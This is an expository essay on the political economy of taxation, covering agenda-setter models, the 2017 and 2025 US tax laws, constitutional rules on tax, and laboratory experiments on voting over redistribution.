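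Suppose A is current law and the setter represents the richest group, and so ranks B first, C second and A last. With one vote, the setter can get only C, because A defeats B. With two votes, the setter proposes B first. Everyone knows that if B fails, the setter will propose C, and C will defeat A, so the first vote is a choice between B now and C later. The poorest pay 2 under B and 3 under C, so they vote with the richest for B. B becomes law, although the poorest and middle groups prefer A to B.

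Ali and colleagues proved that, given enough rounds, the setter always gets their favourite policy if and only if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. This condition, called manipulability, fails for a single flat tax rate, because no majority prefers another rate to the median voter's favourite. It holds once the setter can add transfers to particular groups, and under simple majority rule three rounds are then enough for the setter to get their favourite policy.

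Deadlines also matter, because the setter has less power if legislators can reopen the question indefinitely. A setter therefore gains from a fixed date after which bargaining must stop, and Ali and colleagues note that the setter may benefit from inventing one.

### The US tax laws of 2017 and 2025

In the United States, tax bills begin in the House of Representatives, where the Ways and Means Committee drafts them. The House Rules Committee then writes a special rule that sets which amendments members may offer, and a majority of the House must adopt the rule. In the Senate, ending debate on an ordinary bill takes the votes of three fifths of the members. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending bills, limits debate to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass the bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Budget Reconciliation Measures Enacted into Law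 Since 1980* (2025), Congress has sent the President 28 reconciliation acts.

Reconciliation bills are subject to six tests known as the Byrd rule, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* describes as a ban on matter extraneous to the budget. One test excludes provisions that would increase the deficit after the years the budget covers, so tax cuts passed through reconciliation usually have an expiry date.

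Republicans passed the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 through reconciliation. It cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent with no expiry date. Lower individual rates, a larger standard deduction and a larger child tax credit were among the provisions due to end after 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*, so the reversion point for 2026 was a tax increase on most households. In May 2025 the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which estimates the revenue effects of tax bills for Congress, put the ten-year cost of extending the lower rates at $2.2 trillion and the standard deduction at $1.3 trillion. The bill grouped these items under a heading that included the words "Permanently Preventing Tax Hikes".

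The Romer–Rosenthal formula shows why the expiry date mattered. If the decisive member of Congress wanted tax cuts worth $2 trillion and the reversion point was zero, that member would accept any package up to $4 trillion. If cuts worth $2 trillion had already been permanent, the same member would have refused anything larger.

The votes were as close as the model predicts for a well-informed setter. The House passed its own version in May 2025 by 215 to 214, after a debate that began at 3 a.m. Brownstein's *OBBBA Summary and Analysis* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the sponsors had published their final changes at nine the previous evening. The Senate passed the bill by 51 to 50 on July 1, as Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* records. According to Brownstein's timeline, the House Rules Committee approved a rule for the Senate's version by 7 to 6 the next day, the House accepted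 that version by 218 to 214 on July 3, and the President signed it on July 4. Close votes are only weak evidence for the model, however, because a party with a small majority produces them whenever members vote on party lines. If the bill had failed in July, Congress would also have had nearly six months to try again before the cuts expired.

The Senate majority also changed how it measured the bill's cost. It let the chair of the Budget Committee compare the bill with a continuation of current policy rather than with the law as written, under which the 2017 cuts would end. According to Bessemer Trust's *Overview of Selected Provisions in Reconciliation Legislation* (2025), a wealth manager's summary, no earlier reconciliation bill had used this technique, which allowed most of the tax cuts to continue indefinitely.

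The choice of baseline could reverse the sign of an estimate. The 2017 law had suspended the deduction for most people's moving expenses until the end of 2025, and the 2025 bill extended the suspension with some changes. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Estimated Revenue Effects Relative to the Present Law Baseline* (2025) shows this item raising $13.6 billion over ten years, while its *Estimated Revenue Effects Relative to a Current Policy Baseline of Tax Provisions* (2025) shows it losing $0.9 billion.

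The new law also created reversion points of its own. Its tax reductions on tips and overtime end after 2028, while the lower individual rates have no end date. If a future Congress lets the temporary reductions lapse, taxes will rise on waiters and hourly workers, so a bill to renew them could help pass other provisions that would fail alone.

An expiry date helps whoever controls the agenda when a tax cut expires, and they may not be the people who wrote it. The tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were due to end after 2012, when Democrats held the Senate and the presidency. The resulting law kept the cuts for most people and restored a higher top rate. An expiry date also does not prove that the drafters meant to create a threat, since the Byrd rule requires one for many tax cuts and a shorter duration lowers a cut's estimated cost. The drafters still chose which cuts would expire, and in 2017 they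 chose those for individuals.

### Majorities that choose their own rules

The Senate's new baseline illustrates an objection that the political scientist William Riker raised to structure-induced equilibrium. If procedures decide which tax becomes law, people who disagree about taxes will also disagree about procedures. In the table of voting orders, each order elects a different schedule when people vote for whichever they like better. A majority therefore prefers the order that leads to A over the one that leads to B, B's order over C's, and C's order over A's, so the cycle over taxes becomes a cycle over rules. Riker (1982), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants".

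Defenders of the theory reply that changing a rule is harder than changing a policy. It often takes more than a simple majority, a failed attempt can bring punishment from the people in charge, and the old rule stays in force unless a specific replacement defeats it. The Senate's history supports them. Shepsle (2016) recounts in *The Rules of the Game* that from 1949 members tried to revise the limits on ending debate at the start of almost every Congress, and for decades they failed because they could not get enough votes to end debate on the revision itself.

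Shepsle nevertheless moved some way towards Riker. He came to see rules as part of the equilibrium, because they last only while enough members find it worthwhile to obey them, and a self-governing body can break its own. The House adopts special rules for individual bills by simple majority, so a closed rule binds its members only to a restriction they have just accepted. The Senate's rules are harder to rewrite, but in 2025 a majority kept the Byrd rule and changed the baseline used to determine whether the tax cuts broke it.

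## Choosing tax rules before incomes are known

Riker's objection applies when people know which tax each procedure leads to and what that tax would cost them. People who choose a rule before they know their own incomes have less reason to disagree about it. Brennan and Buchanan (1980), in *The Power to Tax*, compare this choice to tennis. A player who has just hit the ball into the net may wish the net were lower, but accepted its height before the match. Brennan and Buchanan call a choice made under existing rules "in-period" and a choice of the rules themselves "constitutional".

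### Redistribution as insurance

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock applied this distinction to redistribution in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*, they imagine someone drawing up a constitution without knowing whether good or bad years lie ahead. An extra dollar is worth more in a bad year, so this person would want insurance that collects in good years and pays out in bad ones. Private firms could hardly sell it, because few people have enough money to buy it at the start of their lives, the contracts would be hard to enforce, and customers could earn less in order to claim. A tax that pays for transfers can provide this insurance instead, and people may accept its costs if everyone has to take part.

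Suppose three groups of equal size would earn 10, 50 and 90 without a tax. The elasticity is 1, so a flat tax of 10 percent reduces all incomes by 10 percent. The table shows each person's income after tax plus the equal payment, minus the cost of the effort of earning that income. Wellbeing is the logarithm of this amount. The last column gives the guaranteed amount that is worth as much as an equal chance of being in each group.

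| Tax rate | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Worth of an equal chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 17.8 |
| 23% | 11.8 | 23.7 | 35.5 | 21.5 |
| 44% | 13.9 | 20.2 | 26.4 | 19.5 |

The median voter earns exactly the average and has nothing to gain from a tax, so a majority vote leads to a rate of zero. Someone who doesn't know which group they will be in, and thinks each equally likely, chooses about 23 percent because they dislike risk. The middle column is also the average of the three groups, and it falls as the tax rises, so a person who cared only about the average would choose zero too.

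A vote can also produce more redistribution than the constitutional choice. If the groups earned 20, 20 and 110, the average would still be 50, but the median voter would choose 38 percent, while a person who didn't know their group would choose 24 percent. Buchanan and Tullock expected majorities to redistribute too much, because the winning side ignores what the losers pay. They also saw no reason to expect the money to go from rich to poor, since any group can belong to a winning coalition.

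The insurance works only if people cannot cancel it later. Once the three groups in the table know their incomes, the middle group gains 1.3 and the richest gains 9.5 from abolishing the 23 percent tax, so repeal wins by two to one. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of two hunters who agree, before setting out, to share their catch. After the hunt, the luckier one would credit skill for the result and be reluctant to share.

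### Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchanan

The idea of a person who thinks each group equally likely comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued in 1953 that moral judgments about society should be made from this position. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, traces the argument back to a paragraph by William Vickrey in 1945. Combined with the standard theory of choice under risk, the argument leads to the utilitarian rule. Harsanyi later added that this observer must take on the tastes as well as the income of the person whose place they occupy.

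Mongin doubts that the argument establishes utilitarianism. Not knowing one's position is not the same as having an equal chance of every position. People also differ in how much risk they will accept, so two impartial observers with the same facts could recommend different taxes.

The philosopher John Rawls, who made the phrase "veil of ignorance" famous, rejected the use of probabilities in this choice. The people behind his veil know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own talents or values, or how rich their society is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls also wanted to keep existing desires out of the choice, because unjust institutions may have shaped them. He argued that people behind the veil would first secure basic liberties and fair opportunities, then allow only those economic inequalities that do the most for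 the least advantaged. If a flat tax is the only instrument, this means choosing a rate of about 44 percent in the example. This is only a rough application of the principle, because Rawls applied it to whole economic systems and measured advantage by things such as income and opportunity.

Harsanyi and Rawls imagined people who don't know their own place in society to work out what is just. Buchanan asked which rules self-interested people would accept when they are actually, though only partly, ignorant of their future incomes. This ignorance comes from how long a rule lasts, since someone who knows next year's income fairly well may have little idea of their income in twenty years.

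### Limits on a government that wants revenue

Buchanan's later work with Geoffrey Brennan treated tax rules as protection against government rather than as insurance. In *Towards a tax constitution for Leviathan* (1977) and a 1980 book, Brennan and Buchanan asked what limits a citizen would set on a government that collects all the revenue it can. They did not predict that every government would do so, but they thought limits could be worthwhile even if few would.

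This assumption reverses some standard advice. Economists usually favour a broad tax base with few exemptions, but Brennan and Buchanan's citizen wants some ways to avoid tax, because they discourage the government from setting very high rates. The case for a single rate also becomes less clear. If a person would earn 100 without tax, again with an elasticity of 1, a flat tax can collect at most 25 from them, at a rate of 50 percent. If the first 20 of income is exempt, the maximum falls to 16, at a rate of 40 percent. A clause that requires one rate on all income could therefore increase the government's maximum revenue, although many supporters of such a clause want smaller government.

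Apolte (2007), in *Why Brennan and Buchanan are wrong (after all)*, argues that slightly more realistic assumptions reverse their recommendations. Apolte also points to the unsolved problem that a government strong enough to protect property can confiscate it.

### The temptation to tax past savings

There is a case for lasting tax rules even if everyone knows their income. Suppose three people would save 0, 25 and 125 if savings were tax-free, and the elasticity of saving is 1. The middle saver saves half the average, so by the favourite-rate formula this voter wants a 33 percent tax before anyone saves. Once people have saved, a tax can no longer discourage that saving, so the elasticity is zero and the same voter wants a rate of 100 percent. If people expect this, they save nothing and the tax raises nothing. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best tax to promise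 is not the best tax to levy after people have acted on the promise.

Brennan and Buchanan show that even a revenue-maximizing government would want a binding limit on its tax rate if it expected to stay in power, because it collects more from people who trust the rate to stay moderate than from people who save nothing. Without a binding rule, it might still keep taxes moderate for a time so that people keep saving. A government that expects to lose power soon has less reason to do so. In their example, a government that comes to power one year in ten takes all income after people have earned it, while in other years the tax is 10 percent. People who don't mind risk work as though the rate were always 19 percent.

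Brennan and Buchanan conclude that citizens should insist on tax rates that governments announce in advance and cannot change afterwards. Advance notice does little to protect existing wealth, though, because people built it up over many years and cannot quickly undo their past saving. They see this problem as one logical basis for Proposition 13, the 1978 amendment that capped California's property tax at 1 percent of market value.

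The problem remains even when those who set taxes have good intentions. In the foreword to a later edition of *The Power to Tax*, Brennan notes that an unexpected retroactive tax is efficient by the usual standards of tax theory, because people cannot change what they have already done. An AI tax designer that recalculated the best schedule every year would keep choosing heavy taxes on past savings unless its charter prohibited them.

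### Uniform rates and ability to pay

Some US state constitutions restrict the shape of the income tax. Illinois allows only a single rate, and Michigan forbids a graduated tax. Pennsylvania requires uniform taxes within each class of subjects, and its courts have read this to rule out graduated rates on income. A flat rate with an exemption is still progressive, but these clauses leave little room for voting cycles. Voters in some states have since voted on whether to keep them.

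Supporters often defend a single tax rate as fair. *The Puzzling Case for Proportionate Taxation* (2013), which examines such claims critically, notes that Robert Hall and Alvin Rabushka called it "the fairest tax of all" in 1995. Choosing tax rules before knowing one's income gives a weaker argument for a single rate. A nonlinear schedule can generally improve on a flat tax, so a person who trusted future majorities would not want to rule out graduated rates. The single-rate clause makes more sense for someone who fears how a majority would use graduated rates.

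Switzerland's federal constitution protects people with lower incomes by requiring taxes to follow ability to pay, as far as the type of tax permits, but it sets no rates. In 2007 the Federal Supreme Court relied on this principle to strike down an income tax that voters in the canton of Obwalden had approved, because its average rate fell at high incomes. Unlike a fixed rate, such a principle can adapt to new circumstances, but judges must decide which tax schedules comply.

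### Supermajority rules for tax increases

In 16 US states, some or all tax increases need more than a simple majority in the legislature. Proposition 13 introduced such a rule in California, where two thirds of the legislature's members must approve new taxes.

Advocates on both sides compare states with and without supermajority rules for tax increases. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the rules, reports in *State Supermajority Rules to Raise Revenues* that tax levels are similar in both groups. The Cato Institute, which supports them, found in the 1990s that none of the ten states with higher top income tax rates than in 1990 had a supermajority rule. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the rule. Knight (2000) explains in *Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases* that public dislike of taxes can lead a state both to adopt the rule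 and to keep taxes low.

Lee (2021), in *Do States Circumvent Constitutional Supermajority Voting Requirements to Raise Taxes?*, followed states over time and found that these requirements reduced the tax burden at first, but that the effect faded about ten years after adoption. Many critics say that legislators get around the requirements by raising fees, but Lee found that fees did not explain the fading. Earlier studies had mixed results, and Lee wrote in a summary for LSE (2019) that both sides cherry-pick them.

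Lee measured the total tax burden, which does not show who pays, and a supermajority rule may affect that too. CBPP's *Six Reasons Why Supermajority Requirements to Raise Taxes Are a Bad Idea* points out that a simple majority can create a tax break, but repealing it takes a supermajority. In a chamber of 100 members with a two-thirds rule, 51 members could pass a deduction for high earners, and 34 could then block its repeal indefinitely.

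Supermajority rules may also fail to protect minorities. *Do Supermajority Rules Limit or Enhance Majority Tyranny?* contrasts Buchanan and Tullock's view that such rules protect minorities with a 2000 model by Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul, in which parties take turns in power. A party may treat its opponents well because they could govern later. If governing alone requires two thirds of the seats, a party that has them may see little risk that its opponents will soon have as many, so it has less reason to compromise.

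### Objections to deciding in advance

People who write constitutions usually have a good idea of their prospects. Suppose everyone in the first example thinks they have an 80 percent chance of staying in their group and a 10 percent chance of moving to each of the others. The groups still disagree, with the poorest now wanting a tax of 40 percent, the middle group 13 percent and the richest 1 percent. The middle group's choice wins a majority vote, so this modest uncertainty moves the result from zero to 13 percent, more than halfway to 23 percent.

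*Behind a Veil of Ignorance?*, a volume on constitutional design, generally found that negotiators faced substantial uncertainty. That uncertainty was about political power, however, and a politician who cannot predict the next election may still know that they will be rich. Drafters can add uncertainty by delaying when a rule takes effect. More uncertainty may not affect people as theory predicts, though. In the experiment in *When More Uncertainty Leads to Insufficient Redistribution*, fully uncertain participants chose less redistribution than predicted.

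A lasting rule also binds people who had no say in it, and the people who wrote it may have been wrong about the facts. The person who chose 23 percent at an elasticity of 1 would choose 46 percent at an elasticity of 0.25, so a rate fixed in the constitution at 23 percent would be far too low if the elasticity turned out to be 0.25. Brennan and Buchanan similarly doubt proposals to cap government's share of the economy at its current level, because they regard that level as little more than a historical accident. One compromise is a rule that expires. The Swiss constitution caps the federal income tax at 11.5 percent and authorizes the tax only until the end of 2035.

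Finally, someone has to draft the rule that is put to a vote. If there is no tax, the middle group in the 80 percent example prefers any rate up to about 27 percent to no tax. A drafter from the poorest group could therefore win with 27 percent, about twice the rate the middle group wants. If later changes needed more than two thirds of the vote, the middle and richest groups together could not lower the rate. A vote to put a whole tax schedule into a constitution can also run into cycles, like any other vote on schedules.

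Requiring wider agreement at the start would limit the drafter's power. The economist Knut Wicksell, whose work influenced Buchanan, considered unanimity ideal for public decisions but proposed majorities of up to five sixths in practice. With three equal groups, a five-sixths majority needs votes from every group, and the richest group would reject any tax above about 2 percent.

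## Laboratory votes on redistribution

In a laboratory, researchers can set how much each voter would gain or lose from a tax, which they can only estimate in a real election. In the usual design, groups of about five people receive unequal incomes, or unequal wages for tasks they do on a computer. They vote on a flat tax whose proceeds are divided equally among them, and they take home the money they have left. Researchers can therefore easily see when someone votes against their own financial interest.

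In the laboratory, researchers can also change one thing at a time. Across countries, inequality, tax rates and incomes all affect one another, and Agranov and Palfrey (2015), in *Equilibrium tax rates and income redistribution*, add that none of the countries in such comparisons sets its taxes by a simple majority vote. If researchers randomly assign people to two sets of groups that differ only in the highest wage, a lasting difference in the groups' taxes must come from that wage.

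### A test of the median earner's rate

Agranov and Palfrey based their experiment on Meltzer and Richard's model and ran it with 228 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The five earners in each group had wages of 2, 6, 10, 14 and either 18 or 35 tokens per unit of work, so the middle wage was 10 in both versions. Working *x* units cost a person half of *x* squared in tokens, so each extra unit cost more than the last.

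In a group whose top wage is 35, the middle earner does best to work 6 units when the tax rate is 50 percent. This brings in 60 tokens, of which 30 go to tax, and the effort costs 18. If everyone else also chooses their best amount of work, the equal payment is about 94, and the middle earner ends up with about 106. Without a tax, this person would work 10 units and end up with 50.

The middle earner's favourite rate is 53 percent when the top wage is 35 and 28 percent when it is 18. At an elasticity of 1, the favourite-rate formula for a large population would give about 40 and 20 percent. The rates are higher in the experiment because people in a group of five get back a fifth of their own tax, so a tax discourages work less.

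In the first ten rounds, the researchers imposed rates between 5 and 90 percent so that people could see how the others responded. The groups then voted for ten rounds. In 26 groups, each member named a rate and the median took effect. In the other 14, two extra participants ran as candidates and proposed rates, and the winner of each round earned 200 tokens.

| | Top wage 18 | Top wage 35 |
|---|---|---|
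| Predicted rate | 28% | 53% |
| Average rate when members named rates | 26% | 47% |
| Average rate when candidates competed | 27% | 54% |

Both main predictions held. The more unequal groups had a higher average tax in every round, and the averages were close to the middle earner's favourite rate under both forms of voting. This is good evidence that greater inequality can raise taxes in the way Meltzer and Richard described.

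The theory predicted individual groups less well, accounting for only about 28 percent of the variation in rates between groups. The middle earner proposed the median rate only slightly more than half the time. People with a wage of 35 also worked nearly three units less than would have maximized their payoff, which neither selfishness nor concern for others explains.

Mistakes cost participants little. In an unequal group, a tax of 40 percent instead of 53 would have cost the middle earner about 3 tokens a round, less than two cents. It is notable that the averages came out so close when so little was at stake.

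Agranov and Palfrey also describe an experiment by Grosser and Reuben in which people earned their incomes by trading in a market and the tax did not reduce what there was to share. Most voters had low incomes, so the predicted rate was 100 percent, as in Foley's model, and the groups chose rates close to that. Small groups that met the model's conditions therefore came close to the extreme outcome that Kramer and Snyder found implausible for whole countries.

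### How a few fair-minded voters change a result

Agranov and Palfrey estimated that their participants' concern for other people's earnings and dislike of inequality were at or near zero. Other experiments had found evidence of such preferences. Sausgruber and Tyran (2006), in *A little fairness may induce a lot of redistribution in democracy*, found that a model in which some people dislike inequality predicted votes on redistribution far better than self-interest did. Their participants voted on a single proposal that moved money from richer to poorer members, with none lost in the transfer.

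Whether fair-minded voters matter depends on who is in the majority. Höchtl, Sausgruber and Tyran (2011), in *Inequality Aversion and Voting on Redistribution*, tested this with 180 students in Innsbruck, in groups of five made up of rich and poor members. Everyone voted for a level of redistribution from 0 to 21, and the median vote took effect. These are some of the payoffs, in points:

| Level | Each rich member | Each poor member |
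|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 60 |
| 4 | 179 | 72 |
| 8 | 132 | 92 |
| 12 | 107 | 80 |
| 21 | 27 | 27 |

A rich member earns most at level 1 and a poor member at level 8. Raising redistribution above level 8 makes everyone poorer but more equal.

Suppose a group has three rich members and two poor ones, and one of the rich members is willing to give up 21 points for a fairer result. The votes are 1, 1, 4, 8 and 8, so the median, level 4, wins. If that member had voted for level 1 like the other two rich members, level 1 would have won.

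Now suppose there are two rich members and three poor ones, with one fair-minded person in each class. The votes might be 1, 4, 8, 8 and 12. Level 8 wins, as it would if everyone were selfish. The result would exceed 8 only if all three poor members voted for more than 8. If one person in five is fair-minded, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one of three rich members is fair-minded, but less than a 1 percent chance that all three poor members are.

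The results followed this pattern over 15 rounds of voting. Groups with a rich majority chose an average level of 3.72, where self-interest predicted 1, and only 46 percent of their decisions matched the prediction. Groups with a poor majority chose an average of 7.96, where self-interest predicted 8, and 95 percent of their decisions matched exactly. Only 32 percent of the rich members' votes in these groups were for the level that paid them best. But the rich were outvoted, so their generosity had no effect, and the chosen levels looked as if everyone had voted out of self-interest.

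Höchtl and colleagues tested the explanation with 80 of the students, in groups where a randomly drawn member's vote took effect instead of the median. Everyone's vote had the same chance of counting, and the difference between groups with rich and poor majorities largely disappeared. But the rich members also became less generous, with average votes between 1.3 and 1.5. Under majority rule they had averaged 2.6 when they were the majority and 3.9 when they were the minority, though only the minority's drop was statistically clear. Some of their generosity under majority rule may have depended on believing it would cost them nothing. Agranov and Palfrey cite similar findings by Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, whose participants voted more generously when their votes were less likely to decide the result. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so experiments with groups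 of five could understate how generously people vote in one.

The mechanism also helps to reconcile the experiments. In the unequal Los Angeles groups, the members' favourite rates were 62, 59, 53, 37 and 0 percent. A middle earner with strong views about fairness could have raised the rate to 59 percent at most, because the voter who favoured 59 percent would then have become the median voter. The estimates from those groups also assumed that everyone was equally fair-minded, so they were poorly suited to detecting a few fair-minded people.

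Galasso (2003), in *Redistribution and fairness*, shows theoretically that fair-minded voters raise redistribution and make the middle class less important politically. A wider gap between the poor and the middle class, which would reduce redistribution among selfish voters, may then have no such effect. The Innsbruck groups had only two classes, so their votes could not test this.

### Luck, effort and the cost of redistribution

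In the Los Angeles and Innsbruck experiments, the researchers assigned wages or incomes, but people may think differently about earned income. *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness* (Durante, Putterman and van der Weele, 2013) compared assigned and earned income with 336 students at Brown University. Each session had 21 people, whose provisional payments ranged from 11 cents to $100 in proportion to actual US incomes. Instead of voting, each person chose a flat tax rate, and one randomly drawn person's choice took effect. The experiment therefore measured the tax each person wanted but not how majority voting would combine their preferences.

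At first people chose a tax for the others that would not apply to their own earnings.

| What decided incomes | Average tax rate chosen |
|---|---|
| A random draw | 49% |
| Average income where the person grew up | 45% |
| Score in the computer game Tetris | 38% |
| Score in a general knowledge quiz | 37% |

People wanted to redistribute more when incomes depended on luck or family background than when they depended on skill or knowledge. In sessions where each ten points of tax cost the chooser between 25 cents and a dollar, three quarters of the chosen rates were still above zero, and people gave up $2.25 on average. The average rate stayed near 45 percent until the cost reached a dollar, when it fell to 34 percent. Wasting an eighth of the revenue hardly changed the average rate, but wasting a quarter cut it from 45 to 36 percent.

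Next, the students chose a tax that would apply to their own incomes too, before they knew what those incomes would be. When a random draw would set incomes, the average rate rose by about 5 points, as expected if people want some insurance. In seven of the 16 sessions, 147 students then learned their ranks and could revise their choices. Those in the top ten places now chose 21 percent on average, and the rest chose 83 percent. Whether incomes came from luck or skill no longer made a systematic difference.

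Some people still showed concern for others. Nearly a third of those who would have earned most with no tax chose one anyway. But everyone made the choices in the same order, so Durante and colleagues could not rule out that earlier answers affected later ones. The students also expected to rank about one and a half places higher, on average, than they did, which lowered the taxes they chose before knowing their incomes.

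People did vote in an earlier experiment by Beckman and co-authors, and Höchtl and colleagues describe a similar change. Before people knew their places in the income distribution, they accepted fairly large losses of total income for greater equality. Once they knew, and had to contribute themselves, support for redistribution dwindled. Both experiments support Buchanan and Tullock's claim that people agree more easily on redistribution before they know their incomes. They also support the warning about the two hunters, since people changed their minds as soon as they knew who had been lucky.

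Alesina and Angeletos's theory holds that countries redistribute less where people think effort decides incomes. The students' choices fit this theory when they did not know their own incomes, even if the tax would apply to them too, but gave it much less support once they knew. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) studied MBA students who had nothing to gain from their choices. They could move money between pairs of workers, one of whom had won all the earnings. The Gini coefficient, which here runs from 0 for an equal split to 1 when the winner keeps everything, averaged 0.43 when luck had decided the winner. It was substantially higher when performance had decided the winner, and reached 0.64 when redistribution wasted some of the money.

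### Taxes that outlast people's incomes

In Bénabou and Ok's theory, people with below-average incomes may oppose redistribution if they expect their incomes to rise and the tax will last. Agranov and Palfrey (2020), in *The effects of income mobility and tax persistence on income redistribution*, tested both conditions with 430 students at the University of California, Irvine. Each group had three members with a wage of 5 and two with a wage of 10, and each game had two periods. In some games the computer could redraw the wages between periods. The group voted again in the second period of some games, while in others the first tax stayed in force.

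If the computer is certain to redraw the wages, a low-wage voter has a 40 percent chance of getting the higher wage. On average, this voter gains nothing from a tax in the second period, so if the first tax lasts, the voter's best rate is lower than it would be without a redraw. If the group can vote again, the chance of a redraw should not affect the first vote.

| Chance of a redraw | Tax in the second period | Predicted rate | Average rate, last five of ten games |
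|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | New vote | 47% | 33% |
| 60% | New vote | 47% | 30% |
| 60% | Same tax | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | Same tax | 30% | 16% |

The effects mostly went in the predicted direction. Mobility made no clear difference when people could vote again, and people chose a lower tax when it would last than when it was temporary. The last step in the table, from 21 to 16 percent, was statistically clear for the median rate but not for the average. Low-wage members who had moved up in earlier games also voted for lower taxes, although their odds of moving up had not changed.

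Every average tax rate was 14 to 17 percentage points below the predicted level, which may be partly because of the make-up of the groups. If the two high-wage members propose zero, the median is the lowest of the three low-wage members' proposals, so one cautious or mistaken low-wage voter can lower the rate for the whole group. For example, proposals of 0, 0, 30, 47 and 47 percent lead to a tax of 30 percent. In the Los Angeles groups, the middle earner was between a poorer and a richer member, so errors were less likely to pull the result in one direction.

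Earlier experiments on mobility had mixed results. In some, by Konrad and Morath, a computer played two of the three voters. Agranov and Palfrey suspect that this changed how people behaved, since the effect was much smaller when all three voters were human.

### Brackets, parties and larger electorates

All these experiments limited people to a flat tax or a single scale of redistribution, on which theory predicts a majority winner, so they could not produce the voting cycles it predicts for whole tax schedules. Agranov and Palfrey list progressive taxes among the questions they left open. Ackert, Martinez-Vazquez and Rider, however, had groups of five vote on progressive taxes. According to Höchtl and colleagues, people who gained nothing from such taxes still supported them when redistribution did not reduce the total, but mostly voted for their own interests when it did. This suggests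 that fairness can win support for progressive taxes, but the groups chose between given taxes and could not propose new ones. A direct test of cycling would have to let people propose their own brackets and vote on one another's proposals.

In the experiment in *Tax avoidance and voting on income redistribution* (Jiménez Jiménez, Molis and Solano-García, 2025), skilled and unskilled workers vote for one of two tax schemes, and in the main versions only the skilled can avoid tax. The model predicts that unskilled workers will vote for the higher tax if avoidance is cheap, and tend to vote for the lower one if it is expensive, because a lower tax then discourages avoidance.

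Everyone had to vote in the Innsbruck experiment, so turnout could not differ between rich and poor. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) describes an online experiment in which people pay into a common fund and vote on how to distribute it. Each vote costs 0, 1 or 3 of the 10 units that a person receives per round. Charging for votes in this way could make an experimental vote on a tax more realistic.

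The candidates in the Los Angeles experiment cared only about winning, and voters had no reason to prefer one to the other except the tax. The candidates' convergence supports Downs's model under its own assumptions. The experiment left out party loyalty, factions within parties and agenda setters.

The participants were mostly students who voted with little political context. The instructions in Los Angeles called wages "values" and work "investment" so that opinions about taxes would not affect the results. This gives a clean test of self-interest, but real campaigns appeal to those opinions. Brown students did see the US income distribution, and women and more liberal students chose noticeably higher taxes when their own earnings were not at stake. Electorates with the same incomes could therefore want different taxes if they differed in gender or political views.

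Participants also had far better information than most voters. The Los Angeles students knew all five wages, had an on-screen calculator, and had seen how their group responded to ten different tax rates before they voted on one. Experience also mattered in Irvine, where the four versions of the experiment produced roughly the same tax in the first games and began to differ only as people played again.

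## Inequality and redistribution across countries and states

In the Los Angeles laboratory, groups with a higher top wage chose higher taxes, as Meltzer and Richard's model predicts. Researchers have also used data from US history, US states and dozens of democracies to test whether redistribution rises with the gap between average and median income. Some found the predicted link, while others found none or the reverse, partly because they measured redistribution differently.

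### Measures that give different answers

The easiest measure of redistribution to obtain is government spending, or social spending, as a share of national income. Milanovic (2000), in *The median-voter hypothesis, income inequality, and income redistribution*, objects that a state can tax and spend heavily while returning the money to the people who paid it. A better measure compares people's income before taxes and benefits (market income) with their income afterwards (disposable income). Researchers often summarize inequality in each with a Gini coefficient, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

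Researchers can express the fall in the Gini coefficient in points or as a percentage, and the choice can change whether more unequal countries appear to redistribute more. Luebker (2012), in *Income Inequality, Redistribution and Poverty*, illustrates this with the tax in Meltzer and Richard's model. A flat tax of 30 percent, returned in equal payments, cuts any Gini coefficient by 30 percent if total income stays the same, so the fall in points is larger where inequality is higher.

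| | Market Gini | Tax rate | Disposable Gini | Fall in points | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More equal country | 40 | 30% | 28 | 12 | 30% |
| Less equal country | 50 | 30% | 35 | 15 | 30% |

Voters in both countries chose the same tax rate, yet the more unequal country seems to redistribute more if we measure redistribution by the fall in Gini points. The model predicts the tax rate, so the percentage fall is the better test. According to Luebker, studies that used points mostly found the predicted link between inequality and redistribution, while studies that used percentages found none.

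Reverse causation is a further problem, because redistribution changes the inequality that the model uses to explain it. Lind's simulated societies showed this for inequality after tax, but it also applies to inequality before tax. In Milanovic's data, the market-income Gini was 46.3 in Sweden in 1981 and 46.4 in the United States in 1979. If public pensions count as market income, the figures become 33.7 and 43.4. Many retired Swedes lived almost entirely on state pensions, and some would have saved more or worked longer without them. A generous pension system can therefore raise measured market inequality, which it is then counted as reducing. Benefits that allow low-paid people to stop working have a similar effect.

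### Early tests on government spending

In 1983, Meltzer and Richard published a test of their model using about forty years of US data. They counted services such as schools, health care and fire protection as redistribution in kind. The share of income that the government redistributed grew from 12 to 22 percent, and spending rose and fell with the ratio of average to median income, as their model implies. The history of one country is weak evidence, because many other things that affect spending also changed during this period.

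US states allow a comparison of many electorates over the same years. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the median voter model explain the size of government*, adapted the model to state governments and followed them from 1979 to 1991. They found little evidence that the share of income devoted to redistribution grew with inequality, and the result held under several statistical methods. Francisco Rodríguez also rejected the model in a 1999 study of US states. States are a hard test for the model, though, because the federal government does much of the redistributing and high earners can move to another state.

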